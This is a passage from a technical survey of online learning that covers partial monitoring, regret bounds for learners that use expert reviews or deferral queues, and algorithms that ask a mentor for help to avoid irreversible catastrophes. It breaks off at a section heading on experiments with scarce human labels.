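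An operator doesn't have to calculate V or choose a different algorithm for each type of game. In a second version, the learner lowers η based on the values of the optimisation problems it has already solved. This version matches every bound in the table up to constants and small additive terms.

### Dividing squared regret by information

Exploration by optimisation protects against an adversary. If outcomes are random with fixed frequencies, the learner can instead measure how much each action would teach it. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, extended a method that Russo and Van Roy had proposed for bandits in 2014. In each round, the learner chooses the probabilities that minimize

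$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{expected information gained}}$$

The algorithm estimates its regret with an upper bound based on its data so far. It measures the information gained by how much its uncertainty about the unknown quantities falls. Randomizing between two actions is always enough to reach the minimum.

For example, suppose predicting A could be up to 0.05 worse than the best action, and asking could be up to 0.5 worse. Only asking provides information. If the learner asks with probability p, the ratio is proportional to (0.05 + 0.45p)²/p, which is smallest at p = 11%. Once the limit for predicting A has fallen to 0.005, the best p is about 1%, so the learner explores less without anyone having to set γ.

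Optimism and Thompson sampling, two standard methods for bandits, can fail here. Optimism takes the action with the best plausible result, and Thompson sampling draws a plausible state of the world at random and takes the best action for it. If asking has a loss of 1, it is not the best action under any outcome frequencies, so neither method ever asks.

The ratio uses the square of the expected regret so that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can bound the total expected regret by the square root of the product of the summed ratios and the total information. The total information grows only as log T, since the nth observation of the same quantity adds about 1/n. In an easy game, actions that might still be best provide enough information to keep the ratio below a constant, so regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

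In a hard game, the informative action has a fixed extra loss. Let Δ be the estimated regret of the action that currently looks best. Reducing this estimate to Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations, so the next observation adds about Δ² of information, and the ratio of squared regret to information gain grows as 1/Δ. Rounds with Δ below some ε add at most εT to the regret, and the others add about √(T/ε). These two terms are equal at ε = T^(−1/3), which gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3).

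### Linear games

If each of a bandit's 20 actions can be right or wrong independently of the others, its loss table needs a column for every combination, or 1,048,576 columns. Linear partial monitoring represents the unknown as a list of d numbers. Each action's reward and signal are known weighted sums of these numbers, with noise added to the signal. The bandit then needs only 20 numbers. The regret bounds of Kirschner and colleagues depend on d and on how well reward differences can be estimated from the signals, but not directly on the number of actions.

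One such game models pairwise comparison. The learner picks two items and collects both rewards, but sees only a noisy measurement of the difference between them. The game is still locally observable, and √T regret is possible.

*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* brings finite games with random outcomes into the same framework by treating the outcome frequencies as the unknown numbers. The learner must then use the fact that frequencies can't be negative. In one of the paper's examples, the first action always has a reward of 1, the second always has a reward of 0, and neither produces a useful signal. The first action is always better, but a learner that allowed negative frequencies could never rule out the second. With such constraints, information-directed sampling achieves nearly the best rate in every game with finitely many actions.

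For adversarial losses, *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (October 2025) simplifies exploration by optimisation. It fixes the formula for the loss estimates in advance, so the learner optimises only the N probabilities. In easy games with bounded signals, the regret is of order β√(dT ln N), where β measures how heavily the learner must weight the signals to reconstruct a loss difference.

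Suppose a user's rating depends 90% on the average quality of all possible answers and 10% on the quality of the answer the user received. Subtracting the expected ratings of two answers cancels the common part and leaves a tenth of the difference in their quality, so the learner has to multiply the result by ten. This makes the bound ten times larger than for an ordinary bandit, and the paper proves that this factor is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors.

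Averaging can even make a game hopeless. In the earlier example with 20 groups of 50 prompts, suppose the reviewer reports only the average grade of a group's drafts. All 50 prompts in a group then produce the same signal, so the learner can't tell which of them is best.

### When each question is different

Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, study games in which the learner sees a description of each question, called the context, before it acts. The outcome probabilities may depend on the context in any way, as long as the learner's class of prediction models contains the true relationship. The loss and signal tables stay the same in every round, and the game has no degenerate or duplicate actions. An adversary may choose the contexts, but the outcomes are random.

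The learner first predicts the outcome probabilities, and from them the loss of every action. In hard games, it usually takes the action with the lowest predicted loss and otherwise picks one at random. In easy games, it takes each other action a with probability

$$\frac{1}{N + \kappa \cdot \text{gap}_a}$$

where the gap is the action's predicted loss minus the lowest predicted loss. With three actions, κ = 100 and gaps of 0.05 and 0.4, the probabilities are 12.5% and 2.3%, which leaves 85% for the leading action. Researchers already used this rule for contextual bandits. It also suits easy partial monitoring games, because better actions automatically have higher probabilities, as they do after the water has flowed downhill.

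The regret is of order sN√(TE) in easy games and (NvT)^(2/3)·E^(1/3) in hard ones, where E is the total prediction error. For a finite class of M models, E is of order ln M. Apart from updating its prediction model, the learner solves no optimisation problem in each round. If the contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, another version of the algorithm refits the model only O(log T) times.

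Balagopalan and colleagues tested the rule for easy games on 12,648 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. For each question, the learner could use the answer of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, or take a loss of 1 to use the answer of a larger one, Llama-2-13B. It learned whether the two answers agreed only when it used the larger model. Using the small model's answer when the two disagreed had a loss of between 1.8 and 3.3, depending on the run. At a loss of 2, using the larger model has the lower expected loss when the probability of disagreement is above 50%, and at 3.3 when it is above 30%.

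Over 20 random orders of the questions, the rule had a lower average total loss than CBPSide, an earlier algorithm for contextual partial monitoring. With decision trees instead of a linear model, it also did better than PG-TS, a form of Thompson sampling for apple tasting. Explore-then-commit was competitive despite its worse rate because the run was short. In a synthetic game where asking had a loss between 0.1 and 0.45, the rule did better than CBPSide and explore-then-commit, and about as well as a randomized version of CBPSide that takes more computation.

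These tests favour the algorithms somewhat, because the experimenters tuned each one on the same runs they used to compare them. The larger model's answer also counted as correct even when it was wrong. Both games were easy, so the experiments don't show how the rule for hard games performs.

### Large games and unknown tables

Computation limits the more general methods. With 1,000 actions and two signals per action, exploration by optimisation must choose two million scores in every round while allowing for every possible outcome. Its general regret bound for easy games exceeds the number of rounds until about 330 billion rounds. Information-directed sampling needs only two actions at a time, but 1,000 actions form 499,500 pairs. If an action is a ranking of ten items, there are 3.6 million actions, and even the contextual rule would have to calculate a predicted loss for each unless it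 could use the structure of the rankings.

All these methods also require the learner to know how signals relate to losses. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open the case where the tables change with the context, although they note that a wrong answer may do more harm for an important question than for a trivial one.

A small error in the signal table can mislead the learner, as with the unreliable reviewer in the previous section. In the second pricing market, if the till fails to record two in every 48 sales at price 3, the seller concludes that price 1 is better and loses about 30,000 over a million buyers.

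## Expert review before an output is released

Checking a post before a platform publishes it can prevent an error as well as inform later decisions. Russo and colleagues call such a check a best-action query. A reviewer identifies the action with the lowest loss in the current round, and the learner can request this in at most m of T rounds. Regret still compares the learner's total loss with that of the best fixed action in hindsight, which is calculated without queries.

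### Hedge with randomly placed reviews

Suppose first that the learner sees the losses of all N actions after every round, reviewed or not, so the whole value of a review lies in the error it prevents. The algorithm is Hedge with one addition:

1. Before the game, pick m of the T rounds at random for review.
2. In a reviewed round, take the action the reviewer names. In any other round, draw an action from Hedge's probabilities.
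3. After every round, update the weights with the losses of all N actions.

If m is larger than about √T, the learning rate η is set to the check rate q = m/T, which is higher than Hedge's usual rate.

The proof depends on a quantity D, the total loss of the best fixed action minus the total loss of a player who takes the best action in every round. If losses are 0 or 1, D counts the best fixed action's avoidable errors, which are those in rounds where some other action was right. Reviewed rounds have no avoidable errors, so the learner's total loss over the m reviewed rounds is, on average, qD lower than the best fixed action's, which makes its regret on those rounds negative.

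Hedge's learning cost depends on D as well. Subtracting each round's lowest loss from all the losses in that round doesn't change Hedge's probabilities, and the usual argument about the total weight then limits Hedge's own avoidable loss to

$$\frac{1}{1-\eta}\left(D + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}\right)$$

Random reviews remove a share q of this loss. Subtracting D, the avoidable loss of the best fixed action, gives

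$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\le\; \frac{1-q}{1-\eta}\left(D + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}\right) - D$$

When η = q, the fraction equals 1, D cancels, and the regret is at most (ln N)/q, or (T ln N)/m. For ten actions, a million rounds and 10,000 reviews, this bound is about 230, compared with 1,073 for Hedge without reviews.

The reviews prevent the most errors on the streams that are hardest for ordinary Hedge. If two classifiers always disagree and each is right half the time, D is 500,000 and the 10,000 reviews prevent about 5,000 errors, far more than Hedge adds while learning. If D is tiny, the reviews prevent almost nothing, but Hedge learns quickly because other actions rarely beat the best one. The worst case for ten actions is in between, at a D of about 23,000, where learning adds about 460 errors and the reviews prevent 230 of them.

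Russo and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret is of order min(√T, T/m). Their lower bound uses two actions that have the same loss in most rounds and differ slightly in how often each has the lower loss in the rest. Because the losses are usually equal, random reviews seldom prevent an error. The constants in the lower and upper bounds are far apart. With 10,000 reviews in a million rounds, the lower bound is 0.04 errors and the upper bound for two actions is 69.

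### When only reviews reveal losses

A platform often finds out whether a decision was right only if somebody reviews it. In the second version of the problem, the learner sees losses only in reviewed rounds, as in label-efficient prediction, where regret is of order T/√m. It decides by a coin flip whether to request a review, and divides the losses it sees by q. The estimates can now be as large as 1/q, so the learning rate has to fall to about q². The same cancellation then leaves a regret of at most ln N/q², or T² ln N/m². (*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also runs a full-information learner on randomly queried rounds, to deal with irreversible errors.)

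The best achievable rate is min(T/√m, T²/m²), and Russo and colleagues again prove a matching lower bound. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and ln N, the rates are:

| Checks or reviews (m) | Check after acting | Review before acting, losses seen only in reviewed rounds | Review before acting, all losses visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 31,623 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
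| 31,623 | 5,623 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 3,162 | 100 | 10 |

In the third row, reviewers look at 3.2% of posts. Regret is of order 5,600 if they check those posts after release and of order 1,000 if they review them before release. A learner that sees every outcome but has no reviewers also has regret of order 1,000. With constants and ten actions, the bounds are about 12,100 for checking after release and 2,300 for reviewing before it. A hard cap on the number of reviews roughly doubles the 2,300.

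The gain starts near m = T^(2/3), which is 10,000 reviews here. Each review prevents at most one error, so m reviews prevent at most m errors. When m is below T^(2/3), this is fewer than the T/√m errors that learning adds.

Part of the gain comes from comparing a learner that has a reviewer with a best fixed action that has none. If the reviewer also corrected the fixed action's errors in the same rounds, the prevented errors would cancel out, and the regret would return to order T/√m for any m well below T. Reviewing beforehand therefore doesn't help the learner find the best action any faster. An operator who wants to minimize total errors should still count the errors it prevents.

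Random losses don't improve these rates, because the lower bounds are proved with independent draws from a fixed distribution, but they do allow simpler algorithms. Russo and colleagues have the learner use all its reviews in the first m rounds. After that, if the learner sees all losses, it follows the action with the best record so far. If it doesn't, it commits to the action that did best in the reviewed rounds. The rates are the same up to logarithmic factors, but the bounds grow in proportion to N instead of ln N. With ten actions and 31,623 reviews, the bound for the algorithm that commits to one action is about 49,000, so Hedge has a much better guarantee even when losses are random.

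### When the learner sees only its own result

Russo and colleagues left open the case of bandit feedback. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer depends on whether the actions' rewards are independent. If the rewards can be correlated, or if an adversary chooses them, every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order √(T − m). Over a million rounds, reviewing half of them lowers this bound only from 1,000 to 707.

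In their hard case, each of two actions is better in half of the rounds. The reviewer's answers look the same whichever action has the higher average reward, so they don't help the learner choose between them. The action the reviewer names earns hardly more on average than the better fixed action, so there is almost no negative regret either.

If the rewards are independent across actions and rounds, regret of order NT/m is possible again, up to logarithmic factors. For example, if two independent actions each succeed half the time, a reviewer has a 75% chance of finding one that succeeds, so each review raises the expected reward by 0.25. When rewards vary too little for reviews to help much, a bandit algorithm that accounts for the variance learns quickly without them.

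### Hints and abstention

A reviewer's advice can be much vaguer than the name of the best action. Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2021), in *Logarithmic Regret from Sublinear Hints*, study a learner that picks a point in a ball of radius 1. Its loss is the inner product of that point with a cost vector, which the learner sees in full after every round. Before choosing, it can ask for a hint, a vector that points at least roughly in the direction of the cost vector. A parameter α, which the learner knows, measures how closely the two agree. When all vectors have length 1, α = 1 allows only perfect hints.

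With about √T/α hints, the regret is of order (log T)/α. If the cost vectors are random, the best fixed point gains only about √T over all rounds, and each hint gains about α, so about √T/α hints are enough to match it. If the cost vectors mostly point the same way, the learner can play the point that would have been best so far. Because the ball is curved, this point moves very little from round to round, and the regret stays logarithmic. The algorithm adjusts its probability of asking for a hint as it learns which kind of stream it is receiving.

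Russo and colleagues point out that this result doesn't hold for a finite list of actions, where the leader can change abruptly. There, √T reviews still leave a regret of order √T. The constants also matter for hints. For a million rounds and α = 1, the regret bound is about 600 with up to 20,000 hints on average, compared with 4,500 for the same method without hints. At α = 0.1 the bound is about 6,000, which is worse than without hints.

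Bhaskara and colleagues also apply the algorithm to abstention. The learner can decline to choose and receive a small guaranteed gain, as if it had passed the decision to someone who reliably does slightly better than a neutral choice. Replacing every hint request with an abstention gives the same regret bound, even though the learner no longer gets any advice. The regret bound excludes any fee for abstaining, which the paper bounds separately.

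### Reviewers who make mistakes

All the results for best-action queries so far assume that the reviewer is right every time. Di Gregorio, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes*, relax this and also ask less of the reviewer, who only has to say which of two options will do better. With probability δ, the reviewer names the worse one. If the learner sees all losses afterwards, its regret is of order

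$$\min\left\{\sqrt{T\ln N},\; \frac{T\ln N}{m\,|1-2\delta|}\right\}$$

In a reviewed round, the learner draws two actions from Hedge's probabilities and has the reviewer compare them. If actions with 30% of the weight are wrong, a single draw is wrong 30% of the time. Both draws are wrong only 9% of the time, so a perfect comparison removes 21 percentage points of error. The variance of the loss under Hedge's probabilities is also 0.21. That variance determines how much Hedge loses by learning, so the reduction in error offsets this loss, as before.

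A reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time raises the second term by two thirds, and one who is wrong half the time is useless. The learner doesn't need to know δ, because it runs a second, two-action Hedge to decide whether to follow the advice or do the opposite. A reviewer who is usually wrong is therefore as useful as one who is usually right. However, the theorem's constant is 25, so for ten actions and a million rounds, its guarantee beats plain Hedge's only above about 54,000 comparisons, even with a perfect reviewer.

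The theorem also holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are random and the learner can observe losses without the reviewer. If the learner observes losses only through reviews, a reviewer who consistently misjudges one kind of post biases what the learner learns as well as the reviewed decisions.

### Reviews that someone can foresee

A learner facing an adversary must place its reviews at random. Di Gregorio and colleagues note that if the adversary could anticipate the reviews, it could give all actions the same loss in those rounds. The reviews would then be useless, and the best possible regret would be of order √(T − m). A platform whose moderators work fixed hours has this problem if spammers post when they are off duty. Bhaskara and colleagues prove a similar result for hints. A deterministic learner needs at least on the order of T/log T hints to achieve logarithmic regret, even if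 every hint is perfect.

Placing reviews at random is risky when a single error can be serious. At a review rate of 3.2%, any particular dangerous post has a 96.8% chance of going out unreviewed. Random placement also gives up the savings in reviews that selective sampling offers. If the two actions in the lower-bound example of Russo and colleagues were classifiers whose predictions the learner could see in advance, the classifiers would disagree on only a few posts, and the learner could use all its reviews on those. In their model, the learner does not see such predictions.

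### Waiting for the reviewer

In practice, posts have to queue for review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures for the second quarter of 2023 showing 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month. In their model, the platform provisionally keeps or removes each post and can also send it to the queue. A harmful post left online does more damage the longer it waits for review, and each post the platform sends to the queue delays the others.

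Their rule sends a post for review if the harm that review is expected to prevent outweighs the congestion, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. For K types of post that each attract views for up to ℓ periods, the average regret per period is of order √(Kℓ). Relying only on the classifier or only on reviewers gives average regret of at least order ℓ. Having to learn how harmful each type is adds a term of order Kℓ/√T, up to logarithmic factors. To get enough labels, the platform keeps one priority place in the queue for a post whose review would mainly improve later decisions.

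*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar queue for language-model answers. The system receives one of K confidence levels for each answer, and either releases the answer or sends the question to a human. It learns whether the model was right only if it defers the question, and only after the human has dealt with it. Compared with a policy that is given the accuracy at every level and faces the same queue, the regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The rate is √T rather than T^(2/3) because, as in easy partial monitoring games, the informative action (here, deferring) is sometimes the best one.

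The algorithm assumes the lowest plausible accuracy at each level, so it defers often at first. A version that used plain averages did worse because a few unlucky early results could make it overestimate a level's accuracy. It would then release answers at that level and receive no more labels that could correct the estimate.

In the experiments, confidence was the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. On medical exam questions, even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for a model with four billion parameters and 68% for one with 0.6 billion. A system that treated the agreement score as the probability that an answer was correct had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm. On two sets of mathematics problems, where the score was more informative, the same approach was generally competitive with the main algorithm over 100,000 questions.

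In both queueing models, the human still finds the right answer every time. Saketos and colleagues also assume that reviews take equally long at every confidence level, although they note that the lowest-confidence questions may be harder for people too.

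## Asking a mentor for help when errors cannot be undone

The bounds so far add up losses, so a learner can make up for a bad start by doing well later. A self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash. Low regret is weak protection against catastrophes like this, even if each mistake has only a small chance of causing one. Suppose a learner makes √T mistakes in T rounds, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. In a million rounds it makes 1,000 mistakes and has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In a billion rounds it makes about 31,600 mistakes and a catastrophe is practically certain, although its error rate is lower.

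In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set a stricter goal, which is to make the total chance of catastrophe shrink as the game gets longer. The learner can ask a mentor what to do. They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, from a serious medical error to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

### Multiplying chances instead of adding losses

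In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who could be a doctor supervising an AI system. If it asks, it sees what the mentor would do and does the same. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs over all rounds is the probability that no catastrophe happens in the whole game.

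The learner never sees a payoff, so all its information comes from the mentor's answers. In reality, people find out whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was.

The mentor follows a fixed rule, or policy, which doesn't have to be perfect. Regret compares the learner with the mentor on the same inputs. In the final version of the paper, published in 2025, it is

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi(x_t)) \;-\; \ln\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)\right]$$

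where $x_t$ is the input, $y_t$ is the learner's action, $\pi(x_t)$ is the mentor's action and $\mu_t$ is the payoff. If the mentor is always safe, a regret of 0.01 means that the learner has at least a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

An earlier draft subtracted the two products without taking logarithms, which measures regret poorly on risky tasks. If the mentor has only a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the difference is at most 0.01 even for a learner that is certain to cause one, whereas taking logarithms makes that learner's regret infinite.

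The aim is for both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as T grows. Total regret can be lower in a longer game because the learner applies stricter standards from the first round. It can't fall during a single game, since the learner can't take back a risk it has already run.

### Using advice about similar inputs

A learner that rarely asks has to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is safe for inputs that are similar enough, and they call the assumption local generalization. Each input is a list of n numbers, and for some constant L, any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

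$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\right| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The first term is the payoff of doing what the mentor would do for x. The second is the payoff of responding to x with what the mentor would do for x′. The closer the two inputs are, the less the learner can lose by copying. The mentor may still choose different actions for two neighbouring inputs, but only if both actions are about equally safe for those inputs.

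For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually indicate similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a bad measure of similarity, and a suitable measure would have to treat the two spots as far apart. The learner only needs to know how far a new input is from the nearest relevant one in its records. It doesn't need to know L or how the inputs translate into numbers.

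Without some such assumption, even a very simple mentor can be too hard to imitate. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the mentor chooses action 1 in one short interval and action 0 everywhere else. Matching the mentor is safe, and anything else causes a catastrophe. If the interval is one of 100,000 equal sections and the learner can ask 10,000 times in a million rounds, it has at most a 10% chance of asking about the right section. If it never does, about ten inputs will still fall in that section. Choosing action 0 for any of them causes a catastrophe. To avoid that, the learner would have to try action 1 in a section it hasn't asked about, and it would almost certainly pick the wrong one. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 90% or more, whereas missing an interval like this in selective sampling only added a few dozen mistakes to the total.

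### Too many regions to ask about

Local generalization rules out sudden jumps in risk, but it isn't enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove this with another example on the line from 0 to 1. They divide the line into f equal sections and flip a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The mentor always chooses the safe action, which has a payoff of 1. The other action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but this falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, the lowest value local generalization allows.

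Because the coin flips are independent, an answer in one section gives no information about the others. A learner that makes m requests therefore knows the safe action in at most m sections and can only guess in the rest. The proof sets f to about √(mT). When m is much smaller than T, f is much larger than m, so the learner never asks about most sections.

With 10,000 requests in a million rounds, there are 100,000 sections, and the learner has no information about at least 90% of them. It guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about 450,000 of them. For L = 1, a wrong guess has on average a 1 in 400,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Each error carries little risk, but there are so many that the learner has only about a 32% chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe. With 20,000 sections, the same calculation gives only about 4%.

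In general, the worst-case regret is at least of order

$$L\sqrt{\frac{T}{m+1}}$$

If the share of rounds with a request shrinks to zero as T grows, this bound increases without limit. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe then falls to zero in the worst case, even though the mentor is always safe.

But the example needs more and more sections as T grows. If the mentor's policy had only 100 sections, the learner could ask once in each. The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too rich. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs are random and not too concentrated in any one region.

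### Random requests and unfamiliar inputs

The algorithm runs Hedge on a finite list of N policies that represents the class. It has two reasons to ask for help:

1. With probability p, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and lower the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy from Hedge's probabilities and note the action it proposes. Among the inputs on record, find the nearest one for which the mentor chose that same action.
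3. If this input is further away than a distance r, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and record the answer. If it is nearer, take the proposed action.

If the drawn policy proposes no treatment for a patient, the learner needs a similar patient whom the mentor left untreated. An even more similar patient whom the mentor sent for surgery provides no evidence that leaving the current patient untreated is safe.

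The random requests limit the number of mistakes by making the game a version of Hedge with randomly placed reviews, in which regret is at most ln N/p². The mentor's policy is in the class and never disagrees with the mentor, so this regret is the number of times the learner departs from the mentor's choice. When the inputs are drawn at random, the finite list may add a few mistakes because it only approximates the mentor's policy.

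The distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be. When the learner acts alone, it copies an action that the mentor chose for an input at most r away, so by local generalization its payoff is at most Lr lower than the mentor's. The total loss compared with the mentor is therefore at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{p^2}\cdot L r$$

This formula applies to the sum of payoffs. The regret with logarithms is of the same order if the mentor's payoffs stay above some positive minimum.

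With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the algorithm sets p to 10% and r to 0.0001. If the class has a Littlestone dimension of 1, ln N is about 14.8, and the learner makes at most about 1,480 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001·L to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 0.15·L. If the learner asked for help only at random, it would make the same number of mistakes, but any of them could be catastrophic.

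The learner also asks the mentor about an unfamiliar input even when all the policies agree on an action, because their agreement is not evidence that the action is safe for that input.

### The number of requests

For inputs with n numbers, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2026, by the same three researchers and Liévano-Karim) gives an improved version with regret of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) requests. It uses a tighter bound on the number of mistakes. Because the mentor's policy acts as a perfect expert, mistakes grow only as 1/p, rather than 1/p², as random requests become rarer.

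For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates are:

| Numbers per input (n) | Rounds with a request, 2025 version | Regret, 2025 version | Rounds with a request, 2026 version | Regret, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 3.2% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.28 | 32% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 53% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.93 | 93% | 0.93 |

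With ten numbers per input (n = 10), the learner asks for help in most rounds and still has a substantial risk of catastrophe. The share of rounds in which it asks falls to 10% only after 10^42 rounds in the 2025 version and 10^22 in the 2026 version. The guarantee that the learner becomes self-sufficient is therefore of little practical use for inputs such as medical records or free text, if describing them faithfully takes dozens of numbers.

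The cause is the number of inputs the learner must have on record. If inputs range over a distance D in each of n dimensions, covering them with neighbourhoods of radius r takes on the order of (D/r)^n answers. Doubling D multiplies this by 1,024 when n = 10. Real inputs may cluster in a few regions, in which case far fewer are unfamiliar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also suggests starting with existing data, so that the learner doesn't have to cover the whole space with requests.

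When each input is a single number, a different algorithm needs fewer requests than the 2025 version in the table. If the mentor uses a cut-off between 0 and 1 and an adversary chooses the inputs, the learner can't avoid making many mistakes, because the class of possible cut-offs has infinite Littlestone dimension. But the mistakes all occur near the cut-off, where local generalization makes both actions almost equally safe.

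The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues divides the line into g sections, queries the mentor the first time an input arrives in each section, and copies the answer for later inputs there. After T/g rounds in a section, it splits the section in half and queries the mentor in whichever half has no answer yet. Mistakes can occur only in the section that contains the cut-off. The first T/g mistakes each add at most L/g to the loss, the next T/g each add at most half as much, and so on, for a total of at most 2LT/g². For a million rounds, L = 1 and g = 10,000, the total loss is at most 0.02, and the algorithm makes at most 50,000 queries.

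All these algorithms also depend on a reliable measure of distance. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs exist, but Plaut and colleagues say it is an open question whether the distances these methods measure satisfy local generalization. If a distance measure treats questions about two different drugs as nearly identical, the learner will apply the mentor's answer about one drug to the other without asking again.

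### When actions change what comes next

So far, the learner and the mentor have faced the same inputs, whatever the learner did. In many tasks, though, an action also affects which situations come next, and some situations can't be escaped. The 2026 paper illustrates this with a choice between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. A learner that has tried neither can't tell them apart, and if it tries the one that leads to Hell, it can't undo the choice.

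Some earlier work avoids the problem by comparing the learner with the best it could still do from its current position. A learner in Hell then counts as optimal, because every action there is equally bad. The 2026 paper instead defines regret as the mentor's total reward minus the learner's when each runs separately from the same starting point. If rewards are 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, a learner that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

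The same algorithm works in this setting. If its total loss in the catastrophe model, with payoffs added instead of multiplied, is at most R, its regret here is at most (T + 1)R. Roughly, R limits how far the learner's chances of being in each situation can drift from the mentor's over the whole game. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a drift of 3% can lower the expected reward by at most 0.03 per round. Local generalization now requires that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation leads to nearly the same distribution of next situations.

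Both the regret and the number of requests are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds and n = 1, each is about 32,000, ignoring constants, so the average loss per round is about 0.03. But a low average loss can come from a small chance of complete failure. A learner that goes to Hell in the first round with probability 3.2%, and otherwise does as well as the mentor, has the same expected regret.

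The paper describes this as the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible errors and infinitely many possible situations. Earlier results covered only finitely many situations. In one of those results, by Kosoy in 2019, the learner can end up doing better than the mentor, an advantage the newer algorithm lacks. The mentor only has to avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of choosing the best one. But Kosoy's algorithm requires a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and has to calculate how probable each one is.

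In all these models, the mentor answers before the learner has to act. A doctor can often answer in time, but the backup driver of an autonomous car may have less than a second.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that explore alone and are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can't rule out that some untried course of action is better, so it has to keep trying everything. Unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, the agent eventually destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, with probability one.

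Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects watching the mentor to change its beliefs, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. But this guarantee only covers performance from the situation the agent has already reached, and it has no convergence rate, so it doesn't limit the harm done along the way.

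*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) uses disagreement between models of the mentor as the reason to ask. The learner keeps every model that is still reasonably probable given what it has seen. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and it uses whatever probability is left over to ask for help. For example:

| | Action A | Action B | Ask the mentor |
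|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 of the mentor | 90% | 10% | |
| Model 2 of the mentor | 60% | 40% | |
| The learner | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The learner doesn't ask if the models agree, and always asks if one gives action A probability 1 and another gives action B probability 1. As long as the mentor's true policy is among the models, the learner is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the mentor would be to take it, so it never chooses one that the mentor would never take.

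The minimum rule is much more cautious than the rules for recoverable errors. When experts with 99% of the weight agree, the selective learner of Castro, Hellström and van Erven checks about 4% of the time. Under the minimum rule, the learner asks the mentor every time if the remaining 1% belongs to a single model that is certain of a different action. Its caution depends on the threshold below which it discards a model. The paper on the minimum rule recommends setting this threshold a few orders of magnitude below the true policy's initial weight, a weight the designers have to estimate.

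Unlike the distance rule, this approach needs no measure of similarity, but the mentor's policy has to be one of the models. If all the models have the same error, they can all give the same dangerous action, and the learner won't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues avoided calculating the probabilities of models because this is intractable in complex environments, though they think it is too early to give up on the idea.

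A learner can also do without a mentor if it can test actions safely, for example in a simulation. The usual bandit bounds are useless here because they grow with the largest possible loss. One solution is to cap the loss in the learner's calculations and test each action with a probability proportional to its estimated risk. The learner then always tests actions whose loss would exceed the cap. Over T rounds, both the regret and the number of tests can be of order T^(5/6), however harmful a catastrophe is. For a million rounds, this is 100,000, ignoring constants. But the learner needs risk estimates that are never too low, and at least one action must be free of catastrophic risk. A car at high speed may have no such action, since even braking can cause a crash.

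## Experiments with scarce human labels for language-model outputs

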